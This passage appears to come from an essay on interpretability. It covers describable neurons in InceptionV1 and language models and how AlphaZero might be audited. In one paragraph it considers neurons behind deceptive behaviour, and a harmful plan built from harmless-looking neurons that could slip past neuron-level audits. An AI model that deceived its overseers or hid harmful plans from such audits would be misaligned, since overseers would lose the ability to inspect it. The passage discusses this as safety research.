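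People may be able to describe a neuron even if they had no label for it in advance. One neuron in Cammarata's essay tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. Most people would understand this at once, but nobody would have thought to train a probe for it. Cammarata also found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which to his knowledge no one had noticed. People can grasp these concepts once someone points them out, as with AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre.

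The same work suggests that a human concept may correspond to many smaller ones inside a model. Cammarata expects "deception" to be a useful starting point but thinks the neurons that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably represent finer distinctions that matter for safety. Nanda worries that even if people could describe every neuron correctly, a harmful plan might depend on an unusual combination of harmless ones, just as AlphaZero's new ideas combined familiar elements of chess.

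All the language models in these studies learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that many of their neurons represent things people can describe. AlphaZero is a better test of whether readable concepts arise without human data, because it learned chess by playing against itself. But McGrath and colleagues mainly searched its network for concepts they already knew, and Schut and colleagues kept new concepts only if a weaker network could learn them. A neuron-by-neuron audit of AlphaZero would show what share of its neurons people can describe, including neurons that neither study was designed to find.
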